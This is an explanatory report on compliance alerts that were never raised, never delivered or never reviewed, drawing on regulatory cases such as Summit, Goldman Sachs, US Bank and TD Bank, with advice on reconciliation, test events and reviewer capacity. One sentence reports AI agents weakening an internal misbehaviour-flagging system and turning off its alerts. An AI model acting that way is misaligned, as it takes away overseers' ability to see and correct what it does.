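# Unreviewed and ignored alerts in automated compliance monitoring

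## What alert review is and where it fails

Automated compliance monitoring uses software to check an organisation's activity against rules and alert a person to anything that looks wrong. Banks screen payments and accounts for signs of money laundering and other crime (transaction monitoring). Brokers and exchanges screen orders and trades for signs of market manipulation (trade surveillance). Hospitals and plant operators use comparable systems to monitor patients and machinery. AI developers use misalignment monitors to check AI agents. A misalignment monitor is software, usually itself an AI model, that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags behaviour its developers did not intend.

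Compliance monitoring software creates an alert when activity matches a rule or scores above a set value. The alert is a record that someone is meant to examine, and alert review is that examination and whatever follows from it. In many of these systems, an alert does not block the activity by itself. The payment still goes out and the trade still settles, so the customer's protection depends on a person who reads the record and has the power to act on it.

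### From data feed to record

Suppose a broker's representative trades a retired customer's account far more often than her interests justify, earning a commission on each trade at her expense. This practice is called churning, and software can detect it with two ratios. The turnover ratio is the number of times in a year that new purchases replace the account's holdings. The cost-to-equity ratio is the account's yearly costs divided by its average value, which is the return the account must earn for the customer to break even. An account with an average value of $200,000 that pays $30,000 a year in commissions and fees has a cost-to-equity ratio of 15%.

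To compute either ratio the software needs trades, charges and account values, and a data feed brings them in from the systems that hold them. Those systems often belong to another company, because many brokers leave the settlement of trades and the safekeeping of securities to a clearing firm. Feeds are a common weak point. Mazullo and Garcia (2025), in *Lessons From Recent BSA/AML Enforcement Actions*, counted 18 actions by three US agencies over two years that centred on failures of data, governance and monitoring in banks' and other firms' crime-detection models. One recurring cause was source systems that nobody had documented, so that the institution could not trace where its data came from. (The two work for Crowe, a consultancy that advises on such systems.)

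A rule or a model then tests the data. A rule is a fixed condition, such as a cost-to-equity ratio above some percentage, while a model combines many features of the account into a score. Both trigger an alert when the activity crosses a set value, called the threshold. A wealthy customer who enjoys trading and knows what it costs her will cross the threshold too. The alert about her is a false positive, meaning that the activity turns out to be harmless. Lowering the threshold catches more churning but also produces more false positives.

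Each alert goes into a queue, and alerts that wait past their deadline make up the backlog. At first review, an analyst checks the customer's age and investment goals, who proposed the trades, and whether the same representative has appeared in earlier alerts. The analyst then records a disposition, which is the decision to close the alert, investigate further or escalate it. Escalation means passing the alert to someone with the authority to investigate further or stop the activity. That person might call the customer, restrict the representative, refund commissions or file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which US financial institutions must send to the Treasury when they suspect a crime.

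The last step is to record who reviewed the alert, when, what they looked at, and why they decided as they did. Closed alerts need this record as much as escalated ones. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), which sets the technical rules for market surveillance, requires firms to keep a record for five years of why they did or did not report a suspicious trade. Its recitals give a practical reason, which is that activity that looked innocent each time may support a reasonable suspicion when taken together. For example, a busy month in one account has many innocent explanations, but fewer if it triggers the twelfth alert about the same representative. A reviewer needs to see the previous eleven alerts to recognize this.

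### The broker sanctioned in July 2019

In July 2019 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the not-for-profit body that regulates US brokerage firms, sanctioned Summit Brokerage Services, a firm with more than 700 registered individuals. FINRA found that from January 2012 through March 2017 the firm failed to review certain automated alerts for excessive trading. During that time one representative, identified only as "CJ", traded excessively in the accounts of 14 customers. He placed 533 trades for one retired woman over three years, or about seven every ten trading days, and she paid more than $171,000 in commissions. His trading in the 14 accounts generated more than 150 alerts, which Summit received but no one at the firm reviewed, according to FINRA.

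Summit Brokerage agreed to pay the customers about $558,000 in restitution. InvestmentNews' *Finra slaps Summit Brokerage with fines, restitution over broker churning* (2019) put the fine at $325,000, the commissions at more than $650,000 and the customers' losses at more than $300,000. Summit settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no tribunal tested them.

The trade publication Financial Planning, citing the text of the settlement, reported that alerts from one of Summit's clearing firms never reached the trade review blotter. This was the list of trades that Summit's three to six compliance principals (supervisors licensed to do this work) reviewed manually. The principals didn't notice the gap because the blotter did contain alerts from another clearing firm, and they continued the manual review for more than five years. InvestmentNews, by contrast, wrote that compliance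 staff "failed to take heed" of the alerts.

By that account, nobody at Summit saw a warning about CJ and ignored it. Volume doesn't explain much either. Spread evenly over the period, 150 alerts come to fewer than three a month, and even if the firm missed hundreds, as Financial Planning reported, that is a modest load for three people. The firm was still at fault, because its own procedures required it to use the alerts it was receiving, and in five years no one asked where they went. But ordering the principals to take alerts more seriously would have achieved nothing.

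### Five failures behind the phrase "ignored alerts"

"Ignored" suggests that someone saw an alert and disregarded it. People also use the word for alerts that nobody saw and for alerts that the software should have produced but did not. It covers at least five separate failures, which leave different evidence.

| Failure | What an inspector finds | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised | Harmful activity and no alert | Correcting the data feed, the rule or the threshold |
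| Raised but reaches no one | An alert in the sending system, none in any reviewer's queue | Rerouting, then comparing the number sent with the number received |
| Never opened | An alert in the queue with no disposition | More reviewers, fewer or better-ranked alerts, time limits |
| Closed without examination | A disposition with no reasons, or with reasons that would fit any alert | Written instructions for reviewers and checks on samples of closed alerts |
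| Examined and nothing done | Notes of a concern, while the activity goes on | A named person with authority to stop the activity and a deadline for deciding |

Some alerts are never raised, as happened at Citigroup Global Markets. In its August disciplinary report, FINRA (2019) described the firm's alert system for detecting switching, the practice of moving customers from one investment product to another, often with a new sales charge. The system mistakenly left out unit investment trusts (fixed portfolios of securities sold in units), so reviewers received no alerts about switches involving them, and the firm failed to discover the error for years. FINRA identified no customer harm from this gap in the trades it examined but still found the supervision unreasonable. Gaps can occur in the data as well as in the alert rules. FINRA (2019) reported the following month that PlanMember Securities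 used a monthly spreadsheet to spot excessive exchanges of variable annuities (investment-linked insurance contracts), but the spreadsheet did not show which transactions were exchanges.

Summit's reviewers did not know that its alerts were reaching no one. At United First Partners, a New York broker, the person responsible knew that the records were not reaching her. FINRA (2025) found that the supervisor, Elizabeth Dickerson, reviewed none of the statements for employees' outside brokerage accounts for about a year of the pandemic. She was working away from the office, knew that the statements were going there, and did not have them sent anywhere else. Account statements are not alerts, but in both cases the material did not reach the person who was supposed to review it.

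The clearest failure is when alerts sit unopened in a queue. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a broker that left over 10,000 alerts unreviewed.

Closing alerts without examining them is harder to prove from outside the firm. Sanctuary Securities received exception reports from its clearing firm, which listed transactions that fell outside set limits. It had no reasonable written guidance on how to review them, and FINRA found that it cleared many of the listed transactions without a reasonably documented evaluation. Without a record, a firm cannot show that anyone examined a transaction, but this does not prove that nobody did. False records can also look more complete than the thin notes from an honest review. At Spencer Edwards, a Colorado broker, the manager of operations put the chief executive's signature on forms stating that the chief executive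 had reviewed customers' stock deposits, when no such review had taken place.

In the last kind of failure, someone knows of the warning signs and the activity continues. A foreign trading fund that was both a customer and an affiliate of the broker Clearpool Execution Services traded through more than 1,000 individual traders. Its trading set off thousands of alerts at FINRA and several exchanges for layering and spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Clearpool was on notice of this and cut off hundreds of the traders but kept executing the fund's orders. At Network 1 Financial Securities, according to FINRA, the anti-money-laundering officer, Michael Molinaro, knew of warning signs in the firm's investment banking business and never investigated any of them. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the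 findings, as did the other firms in the FINRA cases cited here.

These failures should be distinguished because a remedy for one does little for another and may make it worse. Additional principals at Summit would have reviewed the same incomplete blotter. Training Citigroup's reviewers would not have added unit investment trusts to the system. Clearpool already had ample detection. Fixing an early step in the process also creates more work for the people who handle later steps. If Summit had connected the missing feed and changed nothing else, its principals would have had hundreds more alerts to review and might have left some unopened.

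One firm can have several of these failures at once, so an inspector who stops at the first may miss a more serious one. FINRA fined Redbridge Securities $475,000 in March 2025. The firm's written procedures did not identify the alerts its analysts were supposed to use or explain how to use them. It also lacked a reasonable system for investigating the warning signs its surveillance detected.

### What the law requires in finance

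Three bodies of law do most of the work in the cases above and in their European counterparts.

The first, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, governs US brokers and requires every member firm to establish and maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Sanctions A Brokerage For Failure To Reasonably Supervise Securities Transactions* (2019) lists this rule among those at issue in the Summit case. The firm must designate qualified principals and assign each registered person to a supervisor. It must also maintain and enforce written supervisory procedures that state who reviews what, how and when. A principal must review the firm's transactions and record the review in writing.

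The "reasonably designed" standard does not require perfection. A firm may review by risk, and need not examine every transaction in detail if its system lets it focus on the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violation, so a missed alert is not automatically a breach. The rule is most explicit about what counts as a review in the case of correspondence: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." It has no equivalent sentence for trade alerts, but the Sanctuary findings, made under the anti-money-laundering rules, suggest a similar standard.

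The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute against money laundering, applies to banks and brokers, among others. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers it, their main duties are to run an anti-money-laundering programme, report suspicious activity and keep records. Certain investment advisers will take on these duties in January 2028, after a two-year delay. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed assessing programmes by their effectiveness rather than by technical compliance, and letting institutions shift resources from lower-risk to higher-risk activity. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established a programme, its regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how it carried the programme out. Such a rule could make it easier for a bank to defend reviewing low-risk alerts quickly. It is less clear whether an unopened queue of alerts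 would count as a most serious deficiency, and the answer would presumably depend on what was in it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, requires trading venues to maintain effective systems against insider dealing and market manipulation and to report orders and transactions that could amount to either. The European Commission's technical rules, which also cover firms that arrange or execute trades professionally, are the most specific of the three about alerts. Systems must cover the full range of a firm's trading and produce alerts "indicating activities requiring further analysis". Firms must ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis", train the staff who do it, and audit the arrangements at least once a year. They must report reasonable suspicions without delay, not save them up to send in a batch.

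Installing software does not satisfy these requirements by itself. Under the European text, a firm should not report every order or transaction that triggers an alert, because it must assess, case by case, whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. Someone therefore has to judge the alerts, and the firm cannot meet its duty just by generating them or by forwarding them all to the regulator. The firm may contract out the data analysis and the generation of alerts, but it remains fully responsible and must keep enough expertise to evaluate the vendor's work. FINRA's rule likewise leaves final responsibility for supervision with the firm.

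Summit's clearing firm had working software that computed the ratios and sent more than 150 alerts about one man. Each alert was evidence that Summit could have known about the flagged activity.

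## Checking that alerts are raised and reach a reviewer

A compliance dashboard usually counts the alerts waiting for review and the ones past their deadline, so it doesn't show alerts that the software never created. Both counts are zero when analysts have cleared the queue, but also when the data feed behind it has stopped working. Analysts have little reason to ask why a queue is empty, so a gap can last for years.

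### Activity that never enters the monitor

From February 2009 until April 2023, Goldman Sachs left several kinds of securities out of nine automated reports that it used to detect market manipulation. The missing securities were warrants and rights (both entitle the holder to buy shares at a set price), units (bundles, often a share with a warrant) and certain shares traded over the counter (through dealers rather than on an exchange). One of the nine reports looked for wash trades, in which a party in effect trades with itself to create an impression of activity. According to NYSE American's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2024), one of several parallel settlements, that report left out warrants from October 2010 until March 2021, and rights and units until April 2022.

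Extrapolating from the data it had, FINRA estimated that the reports would have produced about 5,000 alerts about these securities, many of which could have been false positives. That is only about 350 a year across nine reports, or less than one a week from each, and reviewers who had never received an alert about a warrant were unlikely to notice that any were missing. According to FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent*, Goldman's written procedures did not require anyone to compare the securities in the reports with those the firm traded, and the case began with FINRA's own surveillance across markets. Goldman paid $512,500, split between FINRA and 13 exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings.

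Merrill Lynch had similar gaps for more ordinary reasons. Between July 2017 and October 2018, it had no surveillance for wash trading, spoofing and several related practices in over-the-counter securities because it had not bought the necessary data feed from its vendor. Its software could have checked warrants for wash trading from 2016, but a coding error excluded them until January 2019. In August 2024, FINRA fined Merrill and its sister firm BofA Securities a total of $3 million for these and other failures. InvestmentNews' *Bank of America, Merrill Lynch fined $3M over “deficient” supervision systems* (2024) quotes FINRA as saying that the firm could not explain why it had chosen some of the vendor's surveillance modules and not others. Velocity Clearing owned the right module but operated with it disabled.

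Filters and default settings that exclude transactions are harder to notice than a broken feed, because data still comes in and reports arrive on time. At two Raymond James brokerages, a data filter kept more than a million mutual fund purchases, all made under customers' regular investment plans, out of the surveillance system. The system also did not review more than a million other transactions, because representatives had not matched them to a customer account in time. The firms found the filter during an unrelated review. They then reviewed the missed transactions and calculated that customers had paid about $111,724 too much in sales charges and commissions.

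A smaller broker relied on daily reports from its clearing firm to monitor trading in low-priced securities, a common vehicle for fraud. According to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for AML Failures Involving Low-Priced Securities*, the clearing firm's default settings excluded all the broker's trades in these securities from the reports, at least 332 trades worth about $27.5 million. Even a reviewer who read every report the day it arrived would not have seen them.

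The largest banks have had the same problem on a far greater scale. In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined JPMorgan Chase $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million more. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues.

TD Bank deliberately left transactions out of its monitoring. The bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring excluded all domestic automated clearing house payments (the electronic transfers that carry wages and bills) and most cheques. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. The department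 also said that executives had insisted on a budget that did not grow from year to year. A technical check can find a feed that was left out by mistake, but people at TD Bank already knew about the gap and did not close it.

### Alerts that misfire or go to no one

A monitor can receive data and still produce no usable alert. IFP Securities, a Florida broker, changed the vendor of its surveillance system in November 2022, and FINRA found that two kinds of alert in the new system did not work properly until 2025. One was meant to flag customers who sold a mutual fund soon after buying it or bought one soon after selling another. The other was meant to flag early sales and quick repurchases of unit investment trusts. These patterns can be signs of switching for commissions. FINRA fined the firm $100,000 in May 2026.

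IFP noticed the fault and worked with the vendor to fix it, but it failed to put another review in place during the long repair, although its procedures required supervisors to review these transactions every day. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $100k fine on IFP Securities* reports that thousands of transactions would have triggered alerts in a working system. That number was probably manageable, since even 5,000 over three years would be about seven per trading day. Someone could have found many of them by searching the trade records for sales and purchases close together in the same account.

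A partial fault is easier to overlook because the system still raises correct alerts. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges Over Class A Mutual Fund Supervision Violations* describes another broker whose system was supposed to flag customers who sold one mutual fund and bought another within 90 days. Because of a vendor's error, it correctly flagged sales and purchases made on the same day but missed the rest.

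Merrill and BofA Securities also had alerts that the software generated correctly but nobody reviewed. They came from three surveillance patterns for wash trading and prearranged trading. According to InvestmentNews, FINRA counted 155 alerts covering about 700 stock trades and roughly 1,000 alerts covering about 125,000 options trades. Each options alert covered about 125 trades on average, so the number of unreviewed alerts was a poor guide to how much trading had escaped review. The firms discovered the problem in August 2020 while answering a regulator's inquiry. In *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading*, Glen Barrentine, a lawyer who comments on enforcement cases, says the lapse lasted almost four years and the reason for it is unclear. Merrill said the findings involved no harm to clients.

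Alerts can also stop because someone or something interferes with them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened an internal system for flagging misbehaviour and turned off its alerts, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

### Listing and counting what should arrive

Six checks address these failures, and each depends on the ones before it. The enforcement cases show which checks a firm lacked, but not how often firms that have them avoid trouble.

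The first check is an inventory of what the firm should monitor. It lists every product, trading venue, payment type and kind of account the firm deals in, along with which rules cover each one, which feed supplies the data and who is responsible for it. For Goldman, this would have been a grid with types of security as rows and nine reports as columns, and the row for warrants would have had blanks. A blank may be acceptable, since some rules make no sense for some products, but a named person should give the reason and sign it. For an AI developer, the rows would be the workloads in which its agents run.

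The list has to come from the firm's trading or accounting records. If the compliance team copies it from the monitor's settings, it will contain only what the monitor already covers and will be out of date as soon as the firm adds a new product. Goldman began checking for missing securities in February 2021, but according to NYSE American those reviews applied to new or modified reports. Such reviews miss old reports that nobody has changed, and Goldman did not finish adding the missing securities until April 2023. Having a list also does not ensure that anyone will act on it. At TD Bank, it would have shown a very large gap to people who had already decided to accept it.

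The next step is reconciliation, which means counting the records that leave the source system and those that reach the monitor, and explaining any difference. Suppose a broker makes a million trades in a day and 996,000 reach the monitor. If the missing 4,000 are all the trades in warrants, the firm is monitoring no warrants, even though 99.6% of its trades reached the monitor. The firm therefore needs separate counts for each product, venue and transaction type in the inventory.

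A firm should count every record that left the source as accepted, rejected or waiting. At Raymond James, a daily count would have shown the filtered purchases as a persistent shortfall and the unmatched transactions as a growing number of waiting records. A firm should also compare the number of alerts created with the number delivered. At Summit, a monthly comparison would have exposed the fault within weeks of the first missing alert.

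Reconciliation cannot reveal missing records when both counts come from the same incomplete source. Merrill had no over-the-counter feed, so the vendor's and the monitor's counts would have matched at zero. Only a count from Merrill's own trading records would have shown the gap. Counts can also match when the records contain errors or lack information. The spreadsheet at PlanMember Securities could have held every transaction and still been useless for spotting exchanges, because it did not label them. Comparing total values as well as counts catches some of these errors, such as amounts in the wrong currency, but not a missing label. Reconciliation also does not test whether the rules work on the records.

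### Testing whether an alert comes out

A firm can check whether its rules work by sending through a test event, an artificial transaction that matches a rule and must produce an alert in the right queue within a set time. The event should enter at the source system so that it passes through the same feeds and filters as real activity. It also needs a mark so that staff can keep it out of the firm's accounts and its reports to regulators. Where that is too risky, the firm can run the test on a copy of the system, but this won't reveal faults that exist only in the live system. Test events check whether the system raises alerts and delivers them to the right queue, while seeded test alerts check whether reviewers catch a planted case.

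A test event proves only that alerts work for the rule and product it tests. At Goldman, an artificial wash trade in ordinary shares could have produced an alert every morning for more than ten years while warrants were missing from the surveillance reports. Full coverage takes one event for each combination of rule and product. For Goldman, testing nine reports with five kinds of security (ordinary shares and the four that were missing) would take 45 events, which is feasible if software runs them but hard to sustain by hand.

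The events should also test the limits of each rule. At the broker whose 90-day rule had shrunk to a single day, a test with a sale and a purchase on the same afternoon would have passed, but one with 60 days between them would have revealed the error. An event just outside the limit, which should not trigger an alert, is also useful because it can reveal a rule that has become too broad and will add false positives to the queue.

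A failed test helps only if someone acts on it. According to FINRA, Merrill and BofA Securities should have realized from warning signs, including internal testing results, that nobody was reviewing certain alerts. The firms had these results before FINRA asked, but did not act on them.

Between tests, an alarm should go off when a rule stops producing alerts. Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York broker, had a report that compared the prices its customers received with better prices available elsewhere. According to FINRA, a technical fault left the report without data for 75 trading days (about three and a half months). If a report normally has entries every day, an alarm that goes off when it is empty would catch such a fault almost immediately.

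An alarm for missing alerts is harder to set for rules that rarely produce them. If alerts arrive independently of one another and a period normally brings λ of them on average, the chance of a period with none is e^−λ. A rule that averages 20 alerts a day will almost never have a day without one, but a rule that averages one a week will have none in 37% of weeks. An alarm after every empty week would therefore mostly be false, and staff would learn to ignore it. The chance of five empty weeks in a row is less than 1%, so five weeks is a more sensible setting. Real alerts tend to come in clusters, so the wait may need to be longer still. For rules that produce alerts this rarely, a regular test event will usually reveal a fault sooner.

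An alarm that goes off only when a rule produces no alerts also misses partial failures, such as the 90-day rule that went on producing same-day alerts. An alarm that goes off when alerts fall sharply below their usual number is more likely to catch such failures, provided the firm set the usual number before the fault began. It cannot catch a rule that never worked, such as Merrill's and Goldman's warrants checks, because there is no earlier level to fall from. The alarm should also run where the people or software under surveillance cannot change it, since anyone able to silence the alerts could otherwise silence the alarm too.

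### After a change of system or staff

The system should be retested after every change. Barrentine recommends a retest whenever a firm changes software or hardware that its regulatory systems depend on. A practical method is to run the last few months of real activity through the old and new versions and compare the alerts. At IFP, this comparison would probably have shown before the switch that the new system missed mutual fund trades that the old one flagged. The firm could then have kept the old system running, or prepared a manual review, until the vendor fixed the fault. The vendor's own tests are not a substitute, because the vendor does not know which alerts the firm's procedures rely on.

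The comparison is reliable only if the old version was right. If both versions leave out warrants, their alerts will match. Barrentine writes that the systems in the Merrill case stopped monitoring warrants because of a coding error, and he concludes that firms should retest after changes. But FINRA's summary describes a check that could have covered warrants from 2016 and did not do so until 2019. If FINRA's version is correct, comparing old and new alerts would have found nothing, and the firm needed an inventory or a test event for warrants. Retests also depend on someone recognizing a change. A vendor may update its software without telling customers, and a sales team may launch a product without thinking of it as a change to the surveillance system.

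The last check is that each type of alert has a named recipient, and a deputy who takes over when the recipient is ill, on leave or gone. A shared mailbox isn't enough, because everyone with access can assume that a colleague is reading it. The deputy needs working access to the queue before having to take over. The recipient should confirm that each test event arrived, which shows that alerts can reach a person and not just an address.

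Lists of alert recipients can quickly go out of date when people leave or duties move. The written procedures at JVM Securities, an Illinois broker, made one person responsible for supervising certain filings to FINRA, but that person had left the firm, and the filings went in almost two years late. FINRA found that TradeStation Securities' procedures still assigned a set of checks on low-priced securities to the compliance department after the firm had moved the job to its trading operations department. Neither case involved a lost alert, but an alert sent to the person or department in those documents would have gone to the wrong place. Tying the recipient list to the firm's personnel records, so that a departure or transfer prompts an update, would prevent most of these errors, though it would not show whether recipients have time to open their alerts.

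## Matching alert volume to review capacity

An alert can reach the right person and still go unread because that person has no time for it. The time a team needs depends on the number of alerts and how long each takes to review, and a firm can estimate both before it switches on a rule.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 1,000 are suspicious. The base rate, the share of monitored activity that is a real problem, is then 0.1%. The bank's software flags 80% of the suspicious transactions (the detection rate) and 2% of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate).

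The software raises 800 alerts about suspicious transactions. It also raises 19,980 about harmless ones, because there are 999,000 of those and 2% of them is still a large number. Of the 20,780 alerts in total, 3.85% are true, or about one in 26. This share is the precision of the alerts. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the formula is:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

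If suspicious transactions were ten times rarer, the software would still raise 20,078 alerts, but only one in 251 would be correct. When problems are this rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. An analyst who closes 25 alerts in a row as harmless may be doing the job well, although such runs can also make people less attentive.

A real bank can't fill in the whole formula. It can measure precision from the alerts its analysts have reviewed, but the detection rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the software missed, including crimes nobody noticed.

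### When alerts exceed the reviewers' time

A team can keep up only if the number of alerts multiplied by the minutes each one takes is no more than the minutes its reviewers have. At 20 minutes each, the bank's 20,780 alerts would take about 6,927 hours to review. If an analyst has 120 hours a month for reviewing, after leave, training and meetings, that is a month's work for 58 analysts.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same condition for human review of material such as patent applications and court filings, which AI now helps people produce in bulk. The paper is theoretical and presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but its reasoning also applies to alerts. When the condition fails, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. A backlog count includes only the unreviewed items, so it can miss a decline in thoroughness.

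With 40 analysts, the bank could review 14,400 alerts a month, so the backlog would grow by 6,380 a month and reach 76,560 after a year. If the analysts always took the oldest alert first, a new alert would by then wait more than five months. The wait would pass 30 days during the third month, which matters because US institutions must generally file a SAR within 30 days of detecting suspicious activity.

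If the analysts review alerts in random order, the 14,400 they review will contain about 554 of the month's 800 true cases. If they review the oldest alerts first, they will find the same number on average, but with a growing delay.

### Raising the threshold

The bank could instead raise its threshold. Suppose the software catches only 60% of the suspicious transactions but flags just 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises 5,595 alerts, and 600 of them, about one in nine, are true. Sixteen analysts can review them all. The bank finds 600 cases instead of 554, with fewer than half its analysts, because they no longer spend most of their time on the weakest alerts.

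This result depends on several assumptions, including a large staff shortage. With 44 analysts instead of 40, random review at the lower threshold finds about 610 cases, and with 58 it finds all 800. So the higher threshold finds more cases only if the bank has fewer than 44 analysts.

Another assumption is that analysts review alerts in random order. If the software scores each alert and the analysts start with the highest scores, they first review the 5,595 alerts that the higher threshold would have produced, and find the same 600 cases. They then have time for 8,805 of the remaining alerts, which contain about 116 more cases, bringing the total to about 716, compared with 600 with the higher threshold.

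The example also treats all cases as equally serious, assumes that analysts recognize every true case they see, and allows 20 minutes for every alert, although true cases take longer in practice. If each true case needs two more hours to investigate and report, the bank needs 72 analysts at the lower threshold and 26 at the higher one.

The choice is clearer when the bank looks only at the alerts that the higher threshold removes. Of these 15,185 alerts, 200 (1.3%) are true cases. Finding each one takes about 25 hours of review, compared with about three hours for each of the other 600 true cases. A bank could reasonably decide either way about spending those 25 hours, but to know the figure it first needs below-threshold testing, which means reviewing a sample of activity that just missed the threshold.

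### What US Bank's own tests found

US Bank ran such tests for about five years, then stopped because of the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), its monitoring software ran 22 rules against the bank's transactions. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a certain number of alerts each month. It also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. An employee noted that the number of alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

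In the tests, investigators reviewed a sample of alerts that fell just outside the caps. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank ended the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps.

A rate of 50% is far higher than the 1.3% in the example. At 20 minutes an alert, US Bank's investigators would have found something to report for every 40 minutes of extra work. The 50% may be somewhat inflated, because a SAR records a suspicion and a cautious bank may file one on weak grounds. But a consultant who applied a different standard in about 2014 also found a high rate. Of 68 accounts that the caps had excluded, 26 (38%) showed activity that the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for. The sample was small, so the margin of error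 is about 12 percentage points, but even the low end of that range, 26%, would be far too high to ignore.

The bank also prevented an account that had triggered an alert from triggering another under these rules for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. This removed the repeated alerts that can reveal a pattern. A 2013 review of three of the rules concluded that the 90-day limit had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Another review that year, of wire transfers, found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts (some perhaps counted twice) and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

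US Bank later reviewed several six-month periods and filed 2,121 late SARs covering more than $700 million, 1,528 of which resulted from the suppressed alerts. FinCEN set a $185 million penalty, which the bank could satisfy partly through a $528 million forfeiture its parent company had agreed to with federal prosecutors. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000.

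When the number of investigators is fixed, they use their time best by reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first, as the 716 cases in the example show. A cap on alerts can have the same effect. But US Bank treated its 30 investigators as fixed even though its tests showed how much more a larger team would find. In December 2009 the anti-money-laundering officer had warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The bank also tried to keep the OCC from learning about the caps, and the chief compliance officer removed references to them from a draft presentation for the chief executive.

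A monthly cap also hides changes in suspicious activity that a fixed threshold would reveal. If it doubles, a fixed threshold produces more alerts and a longer queue, so managers can see that the team is too small. Under a cap, the number of alerts stays the same and the extra cases go unexamined.

### When a higher threshold is defensible

A higher threshold is defensible when the firm has tested the activity below it, found few true cases, and written down why it accepts missing the rest. The test need not take long. In the example, a random sample of 300 of the alerts that the higher threshold removes would contain about four true cases and take 100 hours to review, which is less than a month's work for one analyst. If the sample contained none, the bank could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. The firm should also test the activity just below the threshold separately,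 because true cases are probably more common there.

The firm has to keep testing the threshold after setting it. New customers and products change the mix of transactions, and criminals who learn where the threshold is can stay just below it. New York's rules on transaction monitoring, which apply to banks and money transmitters licensed in the state, require firms to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them and to keep analysing whether they still make sense.

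Cost is a legitimate reason for a threshold. The bank in the example would need 42 more analysts to find the last 200 cases, and it might prevent more crime by spending the money on better checks of new customers. But the people making this choice should have seen the test results. A threshold probably hides a shortage of staff if the firm expresses it as a number of alerts per month, raises it when analysts leave, or would be reluctant to explain it to a regulator.

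Even a low alert threshold is hard to justify for some activity. Block, the payments company that runs Cash App, used data from two vendors to check whether the Bitcoin wallets its customers were paying had links to terrorism. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, the software raised alerts from one vendor's data only when a wallet's exposure to terrorism-connected wallets, roughly the share of its funds linked to them, exceeded 1%. It blocked payments automatically only when the exposure exceeded 10%.

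NYDFS pointed out that sending any amount to such wallets is illegal, and that a threshold above 0% without a supporting risk analysis does not meet its rules. Block might have argued that tiny traces of tainted money reach many innocent wallets, and that alerting on all of them would create more alerts than its analysts could review. Under the regulator's wording, a firm could make that argument only if it had done the risk analysis.

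### How backlogs grew

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021, many of them months old. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) attributes the backlog largely to a lack of compliance staff and the company's inability to predict or manage the growing number of alerts. Coinbase's monthly transactions grew 25-fold from January 2020 to November 2021, doubling about every five months. If alerts grew at the same rate, doubling the compliance team would have let it keep up with new alerts for only another five months. Coinbase filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after it first knew of the activity. It paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

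Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. NYDFS found that the company had failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alert volumes and staffing. New monitoring tools increased alert volumes further. Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a SAR. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days from the alert just to begin a case investigation, and 129 days to file the SAR. Block paid $40 million.

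A firm can outgrow its monitoring without building up a large backlog if its software closes alerts before they reach an analyst. Community Federal Savings Bank is a small New York bank that processes payments for financial technology companies, including Wise and Crypto.com. In April 2026, the OCC ordered it to rebuild its anti-money-laundering programme after finding that controls had not kept up with rapid growth in payments since 2020. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* reports that the bank's software automatically closed "a very high percentage" of alerts, using filters that did not reflect the risks of its business.

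The bank must now hire a consultant to review past activity and recommend whether to file more SARs. A 2020 agreement with the OCC had required the bank to have a strategic plan to control its money-laundering risk, so the regulator had raised the issue before most of the growth took place. The 2026 order included no fine and no limit on growth.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* describes a "chronically" understaffed department and a sizable backlog of alerts at Shinhan Bank America, the New York subsidiary of a Korean bank, where growth was not the main problem. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Issues a $15 Million Dollar Civil Penalty Against Shinhan Bank America* (2023) reports that the bank filed several hundred SARs an average of about 119 days late.

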